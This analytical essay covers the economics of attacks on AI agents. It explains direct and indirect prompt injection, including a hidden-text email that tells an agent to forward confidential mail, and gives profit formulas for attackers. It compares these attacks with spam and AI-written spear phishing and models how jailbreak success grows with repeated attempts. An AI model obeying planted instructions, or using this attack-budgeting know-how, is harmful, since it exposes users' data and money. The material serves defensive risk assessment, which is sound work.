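# Attacker economics when adversarial inputs to AI agents cost almost nothing

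## How an attack on an openly reachable agent makes or loses money

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by answering email, booking flights, editing code or paying out refunds. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools for taking actions. A chatbot that only writes replies doesn't fit that description. Many agents are *openly reachable*, meaning that they read messages strangers send them or leave where they will look.

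Some of the strangers who can reach an open agent will try to take it over. Each attempt costs them very little, often a small fraction of a cent. But researchers have studied the economics of attacks on computers since the early 2000s, mostly by looking at spam, phishing and software flaws, and have found that attackers have other costs too and that many attacks that work technically still lose money. Both findings apply to attacks on agents too.

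### Why an agent may obey a stranger

The simplest way to attack an agent is through a public chat window. A customer-service agent has to talk to anyone who contacts it, and some of those people are after money. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) measured profit-seeking attacks on such agents across a range of business settings. Attacks on airline support succeeded most often, about 56 percent of the time. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) listed further channels: web pages and social media posts that a search brings up, code repositories, email, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes in without checking it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) adds the results of tool calls, so a product database or support-ticket system becomes a channel if outsiders can fill in one of its fields.

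*Prompt injection* is text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions when the system should treat the text as data. The attacker can type it to the agent, which is direct prompt injection, or put it in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working for someone else, which is *indirect prompt injection*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an example in November 2025 in which a user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains instructions, in white text on a white background that the user can't see, to forward confidential mail to an outside address before drafting the replies. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent to take harmful actions.

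An attacker who types into a chat window sees the answer at once and can adjust the next message, but has to hold each conversation separately. Text planted on a web page can reach every agent that visits, but the attacker may never learn whether an agent read it.

Agents are open to this because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one long sequence. It then predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that nothing inside the model distinguishes one kind of text from another.

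Engineers have seen this kind of flaw before. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares it to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which a stranger's entry in a web form runs as a database command, and programmers fixed that with queries that treat the entry as data whatever it contains. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, and owners can limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds, but the chance of success stays above zero.

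### The attacker's account

Suppose an attacker makes N attempts, and each is a separate chance to gain something of value V. Then

**expected profit = N(pmV − c) − F**

where

- *p*, the success probability, is the chance that one attempt makes the agent do what the attacker wants;
- *V*, the value per success, is the worth of what one successful attempt takes or causes, before the attacker's cost of turning it into money;
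- *m*, the cash-out share, is the fraction of V that the attacker keeps after reversals, middlemen and blocked payments;
- *c*, the attempt cost, is what the attacker pays for one more attempt, including any fee, account or proof of identity it uses up;
- *F*, the discovery cost, is the one-time cost of finding an attack that works, whatever the number of targets the attacker later uses it on.

An attempt brings in pmV on average and costs c. The two are equal at the *break-even success rate*, p = c/(mV). Below this rate, every further attempt adds to the expected loss. Above it, each attempt earns a small margin of pmV − c on average, so the attacker recovers the discovery cost F after about F/(pmV − c) attempts.

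Similar formulas appear in earlier work. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an undisclosed software flaw is worth to a thief who can use it against many organizations. They concluded that theft loses money when the expected haul is smaller than the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use nearly the same calculation for criminals aided by language models. They multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtract the cost of developing the attack. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, include a separate factor for the chance that a bank catches the fraud after the break-in succeeds. The formula above includes that factor in m.

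An attacker can control far more money than they earn, so mV is easy to overestimate. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied trading agents that read news feeds. One planted item, which cost less than a cent to write, made each agent place about $16,000 of orders. The attacker made a profit of about $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders.

The formula also treats each message as a separate chance. But a hundred messages to one agent that guards one account can empty the account only once, so the formula overstates the return on persistence against a single target. If the attacker sends identical text to many copies of the same agent, the copies will tend to fall for it together or resist it together. The average profit stays the same, but the profit from any one campaign becomes much less predictable.

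### A worked example

Suppose each attempt costs $0.0001 and each success leaves the attacker with mV = $100. The break-even success rate is then 0.0001/100, or one in a million, since a million messages cost $100 to send. Herley notes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if only one person in a million believes a Nigerian prince's offer of easy money, an online population of two billion contains 2,000 believers.

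If the agent's owner charges $1 per attempt, the break-even success rate rises ten thousandfold, to one in a hundred, even though the agent is no harder to fool.

Neither figure includes the cost of finding the attack. With F = $1,000, the number of attempts needed to recover it depends on how far the success probability lies above break-even:

| Success probability | Attempts to recover $1,000 when c = $0.0001 | Attempts to recover $1,000 when c = $1 |
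|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | never | never |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | never |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 101,000 | never |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | never |
| 2 in 100 | about 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 100 | about 111 |

At a success rate of one in 10,000 and the low sending price, the attacker spends about $10 on messages and $1,000 on finding the attack, so the price of a message hardly matters. Whether the attacker makes money depends on the cost of finding the attack and on whether 101,000 suitable targets exist.

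The $1,000 is only an illustration, and real discovery costs can be much lower. *SecPO* (2026) tested defensive training on one model, and the training raised the mean cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90.

Anthropic cut the success rate of its own test attacker against a browser agent to 1.4 percent, but its article still called a 1 percent rate a "meaningful risk". The table also helps to explain why. With mV at $100, an attempt that has a 1 percent chance of success is worth an average of $1 to the attacker and costs a hundredth of a cent to send.

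### Two meanings of cost asymmetry

People discussing cheap attacks often cite a cost asymmetry between attacker and defender, but they use the phrase for two separate claims and confuse them.

Even if an attempt costs less to send than to read, the attacker does not earn the difference. The *reading cost*, d, is what the defender pays to screen and process one incoming message, and none of it goes to the attacker. For agents, d can be high because one message may set off a long chain of model calls. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) priced attacks designed to set off such chains in agents that use tools. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at the providers' list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session.

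The other claim is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must stop every attempt. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with a program that has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds one bug, and a defender with 10 million hours finds 10,000. (Anderson printed 100,000, but that is ten times what his assumptions give.) So a defender with ten thousand times the attacker's testing time has only a 1 percent chance of having already found the attacker's bug.

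Anderson's attacker wants an army's list of informers, and a single bug is enough to get it. A thief who attacks thousands of strangers' agents, however, makes money only if the successes pay for the failures. If each attempt costs $1, one in a thousand works, and a success brings in $100, the thief spends an average of $1,000 to gain $100.

Florêncio and Herley make the same point with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. An attack on these customers loses money overall, even though each one looks profitable to attack. Suppose 1 percent of customers use such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent and the bank username for 1 percent. The attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all reach that same account and have to share it.

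Herley also argues that if attempts cost nothing, attackers would hit every target all the time, and we would see far more spam than we do. The one-success rule also understates what defenders can do. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* lists measures that help without removing any flaw, such as sandboxes, hashed passwords and quick detection of intruders. For the attacker, these lower V or m, or make a valuable success rarer.

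I would not rely heavily on the older arguments, since they date from a time when tailoring an attack took hours of a person's work. A *mass attack* goes to many targets at little cost each, while a *targeted attack* is tailored to one target and takes effort that the attacker cannot reuse. For that reason, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that targeted attacks make sense only against victims of well above average value. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to tailor attacks cheaply enough for criminals to target ordinary people individually. If they are right, many attacks that used to lose money will become profitable. An attack still makes money only if pmV exceeds c by enough to recover F.

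### Attackers who want something else

All of this assumes that attackers want money and stop when it runs out, but some have other motives. In 2026, Google searched a public archive of web pages for planted instructions. It found many pranks and some text meant to drive AI agents away, as well as businesses promoting themselves and a few attempts at theft.

The cash-out share doesn't matter to a prankster or a vandal. Herley observes that an intruder who wants attention is finished after getting in, which is when a thief's hardest work begins. Such attackers may have no profit to calculate, but they still have a budget. Someone willing to lose $1,000 on a grudge can send ten million messages at a hundredth of a cent each, or a thousand at a dollar each, so the attempt cost limits the damage even when the attacker isn't trying to break even.

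In a *denial of wallet* attack, the attacker tries to run up the victim's computing bill by making the agent read messages. The attacker does not need to steal anything or find a buyer for it, because a message can succeed just by keeping the agent busy.

The formula is least useful for attackers who target one particular victim, as a business rival, a former partner or an intelligence service might. Florêncio and Herley leave such attackers out of their main model and treat them separately. Such an attacker looks for the method with the best ratio of success probability to cost against that one person, and other people's caution does not protect the victim. V is then whatever the result is worth to the attacker, which may be far more than anyone would pay for it on a market, and F can be as high as that single success justifies.

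## What spam and phishing earned per message

Email spam is the older business most like mass attacks on agents, because a spammer also pays almost nothing per message and needs only a few to work. Spammers don't publish their earnings, so for years outsiders guessed at them, sometimes putting them at millions of dollars a day. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured those earnings from inside a running spam network.

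### How the researchers counted sales

The network was Storm, a botnet (a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). Storm's master servers passed message templates and address lists through infected relay machines to other infected machines, called workers, which sent the spam and reported which deliveries had succeeded.

The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became relays. As orders passed through, the team's software replaced the spammers' web links with links to harmless look-alike sites that the team had built. The recipients got no extra spam, since the workers would otherwise have fetched the same orders through other relays.

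One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The team's copy of the shop let visitors fill a basket but showed an error page at checkout, and the team counted each checkout attempt as a sale. The other two campaigns, one timed for April Fools' Day, spread Storm itself by offering fake software for viewing an electronic postcard. The team replaced this software with a harmless program that reported back once when run. The team also had to exclude visits by crawlers that security companies and researchers use to inspect suspicious links. At the pharmacy site, crawlers accounted for about 10 percent of the visiting internet addresses but 87 percent of the page requests.

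| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses per sale or program run | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

About three quarters of the messages never got past the receiving mail server, because the address was dead or the server blocked known spamming machines. Spam filters then removed most of the rest, at least at the large providers. In the team's test accounts, Gmail let roughly one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, set slightly looser than the default, let in about one in 760. The figure of one sale per 12.4 million addresses therefore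 reflects both the filters and people's good sense, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

One pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy something, whereas one in 12 ran the free postcard program. The campaigns drew clicks at broadly similar rates, and most of the difference in their results came from how much visitors had to do and pay after clicking.

### Who could make a profit

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or $7.86 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues put the rental price of spam delivery at just under $80 per million. Online pharmacies typically paid a commission of 40 to 50 percent to people who referred customers, so a sender who rented the botnet would have kept only part of the $7.86 and spent about $20 for every dollar earned.

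The break-even success rate leads to the same conclusion. At $80 per million, each message costs $0.00008 (c), and half of an average $98 order is about $49 (mV), so the sender needs one sale per 610,000 messages. An earlier estimate by Judge and colleagues, cited by Kanich's team, was similar, at one response per million. Storm's pharmacy campaign achieved about a twentieth of the required rate.

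With so few sales, the count could by chance have been 19 or 40 instead of 28, but even 40 sales would have brought in only $11 per million messages. It also makes little difference if the rental price covers only messages that a mail server accepts, because revenue per million accepted messages was $33 before the pharmacy took its share.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners were sending it themselves and so paid no rent. The postcard campaigns had to be the owners' work, because their purpose was to enlarge the botnet. The pharmacy campaign's address lists had nearly the same mix of email providers as the postcard lists, and both included addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers. If the owners did send the pharmacy spam, their main expense was labor, which the researchers guess amounted to two or three good programmers.

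The researchers estimate that the whole Storm botnet could have sold about $3.5 million of pharmacy goods a year, of which the spammers might have kept $1.75 million. The estimate is rough because the team's relays saw only about 1.5 percent of the network, and it assumes that Storm would have sent pharmacy spam every day. Still, it shows how a campaign that loses money for someone renting a botnet can be profitable for the botnet's owner. Both have the same success probability and value per sale, but the renter pays for every message, while the owner has a large fixed cost and then sends almost for free. An attacker who already controls stolen accounts or infected machines has a similar advantage when targeting AI agents.

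The conversion rate does not generalize well, and the researchers warn against using it in other settings. The best-known earlier figure came from a 2003 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a spammer who sold an herbal stimulant. He made about one sale per 2,800 messages, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, without counting costs outside the United States. Rao and Reiley also note that the harm would have been much greater if firms had not paid for anti-spam technology. An attack can therefore do serious harm even when it earns the attacker little, and a filter that is expensive relative to spammers' earnings may still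 be worth buying.

### Why a scam email can be absurd on purpose

Many frauds require a conversation with the victim, unlike pharmacy spam, where the customer fills in an order form. In the advance-fee or "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune, then asks anyone who replies to pay a series of fees before receiving it. The opening email costs almost nothing, but a person has to write the rest of the correspondence, and most of those who reply will see through the story before they pay.

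In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) reports that 51 percent of the scam emails cataloged on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named some other West African country. The scammers lied about everything else, yet they kept using the word "Nigeria" when it had itself become a warning by 2012. Herley argues that the warning helps them because it drives off skeptical people before they can waste anybody's time and leaves the few who are credulous enough to pay.

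Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scammer sends a million emails for $80 and can choose between a plausible story and an absurd one. Following up on each reply costs $20 in labor, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 8 | 5 |
| Income | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of sending | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of following up | $20,000 | $2,000 |
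| Profit | −$4,080 | $7,920 |

The plausible story attracts more victims but loses money. Each attempt with it costs about two cents, of which sending accounts for less than a hundredth of a cent. If software could carry on the conversation for ten cents per reply and persuade people equally well, scammers would earn $15,820 with the plausible story and $9,910 with the absurd one. They would then have good reason to replace the story about a fortune in Nigeria with a believable one.

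Herley's general model covers any attack where each attempt costs money. Let *s* be the share of the population that would yield a profit, *g* the net gain from each such person and *w* the money lost on each of the others. Attacking everyone is profitable only if *s* exceeds w/(g + w). This is the break-even success rate again, because *w* is the cost of an attempt and g + w is the income from a success before that cost is subtracted.

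When attacking everyone doesn't pay, the attacker has to choose, going by whatever signs of a good victim are visible. If the attacker pursues a fraction *t* of the profitable people and a fraction *f* of the rest, the expected return from a population of N people is

**N[s·t·g − (1 − s)·f·w]**

Lowering the standard raises both *t* and *f*. The attacker profits most by stopping when the next group of prospects contains just enough victims to cover the cost of the time wasted on the others.

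As profitable targets become rarer, the attacker's best strategy reaches a rapidly shrinking share of them. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker, shown one profitable and one unprofitable person at random, ranks them correctly 90 percent of the time. His best strategy reaches 82 percent of profitable people when they make up one in ten of the population, but only 34 percent when they make up one in a hundred. A tenfold drop in profitable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. To do better, he would have to judge people more accurately, which he can learn to do only by finding many victims first.

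The effect is similar when the same number of people are vulnerable, but to different attacks. When Herley splits the second group into 20 kinds of victim, each vulnerable to a different attack, the share that is profitable to attack drops from 34 percent to 2 percent.

Luck also matters when each try is expensive. An attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 per try and succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before the first success, even if the attack would be very profitable in the long run.

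The model's arithmetic is sound, but Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails is a conjecture. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a reply on the Cognition and Culture website, objects that he counts the emails scammers send and has no data on which ones succeed. The emails he counted would also fit another explanation, that newcomers with little money copy a cheap format that used to work, while a smaller number of better-written scams earn most of the profit.

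### Attacking everyone or choosing a few

Two years earlier, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley had used the Storm figures to compare mass attackers with targeted ones. The pharmacy campaign reached about 350 million addresses and brought in roughly $2,800. Herley assumes that the campaign just broke even, and calculates that an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people for the same money.

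Personalizing an attack makes it more likely to work. In an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, which Herley cites, 16 percent of people fell for generic phishing emails (messages that pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or money), and 72 percent fell for personalized ones. But a success rate four and a half times as high can't make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people.

The targeted attacker therefore has to find richer victims, which requires wealth to be concentrated in few hands and visible from outside. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker should ignore almost everyone. Mass attackers, by contrast, should "attack everyone as often as possible," because their rewards grow in step with the number of targets while their costs grow more slowly, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported from Herley's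 talk on the paper.

Mass attackers' success eventually lowers their earnings because they oversupply their own market. If thousands of criminals can steal bank passwords but few people are available to move the money, a stolen password loses value. Herley points out that this also hurts targeted attackers who go after the same goods, since their attacks take as much work as before.

His figures also show how little a mass attacker could afford to spend on personalization. Pharmacy spam brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per message. If personalizing it multiplied sales by four and a half, the extra income would cover about three thousandths of a cent per message, which is too little to pay a person to do the work.

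### What language models changed

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails written with GPT-4 and argued that language models had removed most of the price difference between ordinary phishing and spear phishing, which is tailored to its recipient. At the time, the model's drafts generally needed human editing to match an expert's.

A year later they no longer did, at least in one small trial. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile, composed an email and sent it. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected "targeted marketing emails" and learned the real purpose afterward. Each person was assigned at random to one of four kinds of message, and the researchers recorded who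 clicked the link:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until it passed the filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by the AI tool | 54% |
| Written by the AI tool, with a person checking it | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could show that the AI emails beat ordinary spam but not whether they were slightly better or worse than the experts' work. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project. It did as well as messages that mentioned the recipient's own work, perhaps because nearly everyone in the group was a student or researcher. A single email would probably suit fewer people in a more varied audience, so tailoring should matter more there.

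The difference in cost was far larger. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, worth about $19 at the average American wage or $3 at the average Russian wage. The tool did both for about four cents.

To estimate profit from clicks, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish earns $136. They based the share of clicks that lead to a successful phish on conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, using 0.6 percent as a low figure, 2.35 percent as a middle one and 7.9 percent as a high one. They put the cost of each AI email at five cents for computing and web domains plus one minute of human time, and the cost of developing the tool at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's work.

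With the middle conversion rate and Russian wages, about 1.3 percent of the emails lead to a payoff, and each email costs 14 cents and brings in $1.72 on average. The attacker recovers the development cost after 10,213 emails at the middle rate, 2,859 at the high rate, and 54,123 at the low rate. At the middle rate, the human expert earns $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while the AI tool makes $95 an hour.

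These profits depend heavily on a conversion rate that the trial didn't measure. If fewer than about one click in 520 leads to a $136 payoff, the AI campaign loses money on every email. The rate at Storm's pharmacy was not far above that, with one visitor in 376 trying to buy. Using the pharmacy's rate instead of the marketing figures, the margin shrinks to about five cents per email, and the attacker needs some 300,000 emails to recover the development cost. But a phishing page differs from a shop, and one visitor in 12 ran the postcard program, which suggests a higher rate. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

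Filters could also remove the profit. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious. If a filter stopped that share in real inboxes, the average income per email at the middle conversion rate would fall from $1.72 to about five cents, well below the 14-cent cost. The model flagged none of the legitimate emails, but the test included only 18, far too few to tell whether its false-positive rate would be acceptable to a company.

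The models in this trial are now two years old, and newer ones probably do the same work better or more cheaply. But at four cents, an AI-written email costs over a thousand times more than personalization could add to Storm's pharmacy revenue per message, which is about three thousandths of a cent. Language models have therefore helped most with attacks between mass spam and expert spear phishing, where a victim is worth too little to justify half an hour of work but enough to justify a few cents. Ordinary people with a bank account are in that range, and the cost of targeted attacks, which Herley described in 2010, used to protect most of them.

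### How far the comparison with agents goes

Much the same accounting applies to attacks on AI agents. An attacker still has to get a message past filters, get the recipient to act on it and turn the result into money, and a low success rate at any of these steps can make the attack unprofitable. The rates behave differently, though, because the recipient is an agent instead of a person.

Storm needed hundreds of millions of addresses because very few people will buy pills from a stranger. Anthropic called a 1 percent attack success rate a meaningful risk for its browser agent. If a message had that chance of taking over an agent that read it, an attacker paying Storm's rental price of $80 per million messages would cover the cost of sending if each success were worth 0.8 cents. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because Storm's success rate counts messages that filters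 blocked, while the 1 percent rate assumes the agent has read the message. It also leaves out the cost of finding the attack. Even so, the cost of renting a botnet would rarely be the reason such a campaign failed.

People also differ from one another, which protects them. In Herley's model, when 20 kinds of victim each fall for a different trick, most aren't worth attacking. Agents that run the same model with similar instructions are more alike, so an attacker who finds one working message may be able to use it on many of them. This similarity can also help defenders, because a company that retrains its model can fix the weakness for every customer at once, while no one can quickly change the judgment of a hundred million email users.

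The largest difference between scamming a person and attacking an agent is the work needed after the first message. A person who believes a scam email still has to write back, keep believing and send the money, and the scammer has to keep the conversation going until then. An agent that obeys planted instructions may forward the files or issue the refund within the same run. When that happens, the attacker wastes little effort on false leads and has no reason to screen them out with an absurd message. Decoys are also much less effective. Herley suggests planting fake victims to waste scammers' time, which works well when each one costs the scammer $20 of labor. A decoy agent wastes only one message, although it may still reveal the attack to the defender.

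This advantage shrinks when the attacker has to sort through what the agent hands over. A thousand hijacked email assistants might each forward a mailbox, but most mailboxes contain little that a stranger can sell. The attacker has to find the few valuable ones and work out how to profit from them. Until recently that took hours of human reading, much like the scammer's correspondence, but a language model can now do much of this work for a few cents per mailbox.

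## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

The profit formula contains a single success probability, p. But an attacker whose message fails can usually send another, so the owner of a valuable agent needs to know the chance that at least one of a thousand messages succeeds, as well as the chance that a single message does. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate at k attempts (*ASR@k*), the share of test scenarios in which at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Each scenario consists of an agent with a job and a harmful act the attacker wants it to perform. For example, the attacker might want an email assistant to forward a confidential file.

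### Why persistence achieves less than it seems to

If every attempt had the same chance of success, whatever the scenario and however many attempts had already failed, then k attempts would all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. That gives

**ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

The formula can be badly wrong when k is large. In November 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. From the 4.7 percent rate, the formula predicts 38 percent at ten attempts and 99 percent at a hundred. The first prediction is fairly close, but the second implies that less than 1 percent of scenarios would withstand all hundred attempts, when 37 percent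 did.

The formula overestimates the success rate because it treats all scenarios as equally weak. If attacks never work in one scenario and each attempt works 10 percent of the time in another, the average is 5 percent, and the formula predicts a 40 percent success rate at ten attempts. The true rate is 33 percent, because at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65 percent of the time in the weak scenario and none ever succeeds in the strong one. No number of attempts can raise that average above 50 percent. Any difference between scenarios makes the true rate lower than the formula predicts, because the later attempts go mostly to the scenarios that are hardest to break.

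Opus 4.5's results look much like what would happen if each attempt had a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The success rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts would then be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent.

### A model with weak and strong scenarios

Real scenarios have a range of success probabilities rather than falling neatly into two groups. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each scenario its own success probability, θ, and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). For a given average, a smaller α means that more scenarios have a success probability close to zero.

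The derivation is short. In a scenario with success probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The density of the Beta distribution is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), so multiplying it by (1 − θ)^N only changes β to β + N. The average over all scenarios is then a ratio of two known constants:

**share still unbroken after N attempts = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]**

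Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

**ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)**

Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of scenarios that remain unbroken by 10^(−α). Each tenfold increase leaves a tenth of them unbroken if α = 1, and about half if α = 0.3.

The table compares three invented sets of scenarios, all with the same success rate at one attempt.

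| Attempts per scenario | All scenarios equally weak | α = 1, β = 20 | α = 0.3, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 33% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| Attempts needed to reach 95% | 62 | 380 | about 123,000 |

The last row is what Feng and colleagues call the required budget, the number of attempts per scenario that an attacker needs to break a chosen share of scenarios, τ. They propose it as a measure of safety, since two models with the same single-attempt rate can have very different budgets. If a tester has already made n attempts on each scenario, the estimate is

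**budget = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)**

Suppose 100 attempts have broken 60 percent of scenarios and α is 0.5. Reaching 95 percent should then take 100 × (0.40/0.05)², or 6,400 attempts per scenario. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapidly growing risk and a modest budget, but their formula gives the opposite.)

The researchers tested the method on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to write something its developer trained it to refuse. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's measured success rate gave an error of 12 points, because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail, when many such requests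 succeed within 1,000 attempts. In three cases, the researchers also checked their predictions of how many attempts a 95 percent success rate would take. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual figures were 484, 320 and 223.

Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen. A defender who tests each scenario only once and ranks attacks by the results may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

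### When to move on to another target

An attacker can also use the model to decide how long to persist. After j failures against the same target, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + j), because each failure makes it more likely that the target is a strong one. In the table's last column, the chance starts at 4.8 percent and falls to 1.8 percent after ten failures and 0.3 percent after a hundred.

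An attacker with many targets should therefore spread attempts widely. A hundred messages to a hundred different agents produce 4.8 successes on average. The same hundred messages produce 2.6 successes if they go to ten agents, and 0.58 if they all go to one.

If targets are scarce, the attacker should keep trying each one until the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls below the break-even rate, c/(mV). When attempts cost $1 and a success is worth $100, the attacker gives up on a target after 24 failures and breaks into 39 percent of targets. With the same agents and the same payoff, but attempts that cost a hundredth of a cent, the attacker gives up after about 300,000 failures and breaks into 96 percent.

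These figures assume that the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt and learns nothing from failures except that the target is hard. A person who improves the attack along the way can have a much higher chance of success.

### Whether the pattern is really a power law

Researchers had noticed this slow decline in failures before anyone explained it. A quantity that changes in proportion to a fixed power of N, as N^(−α) does, follows a *power law*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that a power law is puzzling here, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. They checked this with published data on models solving 128 mathematics problems and on jailbreaks of leading models using 159 harmful prompts. Failures did shrink exponentially on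 each problem or prompt, but the average across them followed a power law in most cases.

Their explanation is that the average chance of a prompt remaining unbroken soon depends only on the hardest prompts. Nearly all prompts that break 10 percent of the time are broken after 50 attempts, and nearly all that break 1 percent of the time are broken after 500. The prompts still unbroken at each stage have even lower success rates. If there are enough of these, the average falls slowly even though each prompt's own chance of remaining unbroken falls fast.

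Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that failures follow a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The Beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to α. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such collection of very hard prompts. Attacks succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, and the model's failures shrank faster than any power law.

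Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli attacked small open models with 400 harmful prompts, using up to 10,000 variations of each. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between a hundred and a thousand attempts, with no sign of settling. At an exponent of 2, making ten times as many attempts leaves unbroken only one in a hundred of the prompts that had survived until then. If the exponent rises this way, a forecast that fits a fixed exponent to a small number of attempts will overestimate how many prompts survive a large number.

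Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard prompts. Both models of attack success used data from up to 100 variations to predict the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000. The Beta model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on another, while Biroli's were off by a factor of 1.2 on both. Other researchers had reported that failures eventually start to shrink exponentially. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, where the curve describes only the hardest prompt once attacks have broken all the others.

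The evidence on exact exponents is still thin. Biroli tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial agents, and most of the experiments required access to the model's internals. The main automated judge was also unreliable. When people checked a sample of one model's responses, they agreed with only 14 percent of that judge's harmful labels. They agreed with 79 percent of the harmful labels from a second, stricter judge, and Biroli's model still predicted well with that judge's labels.

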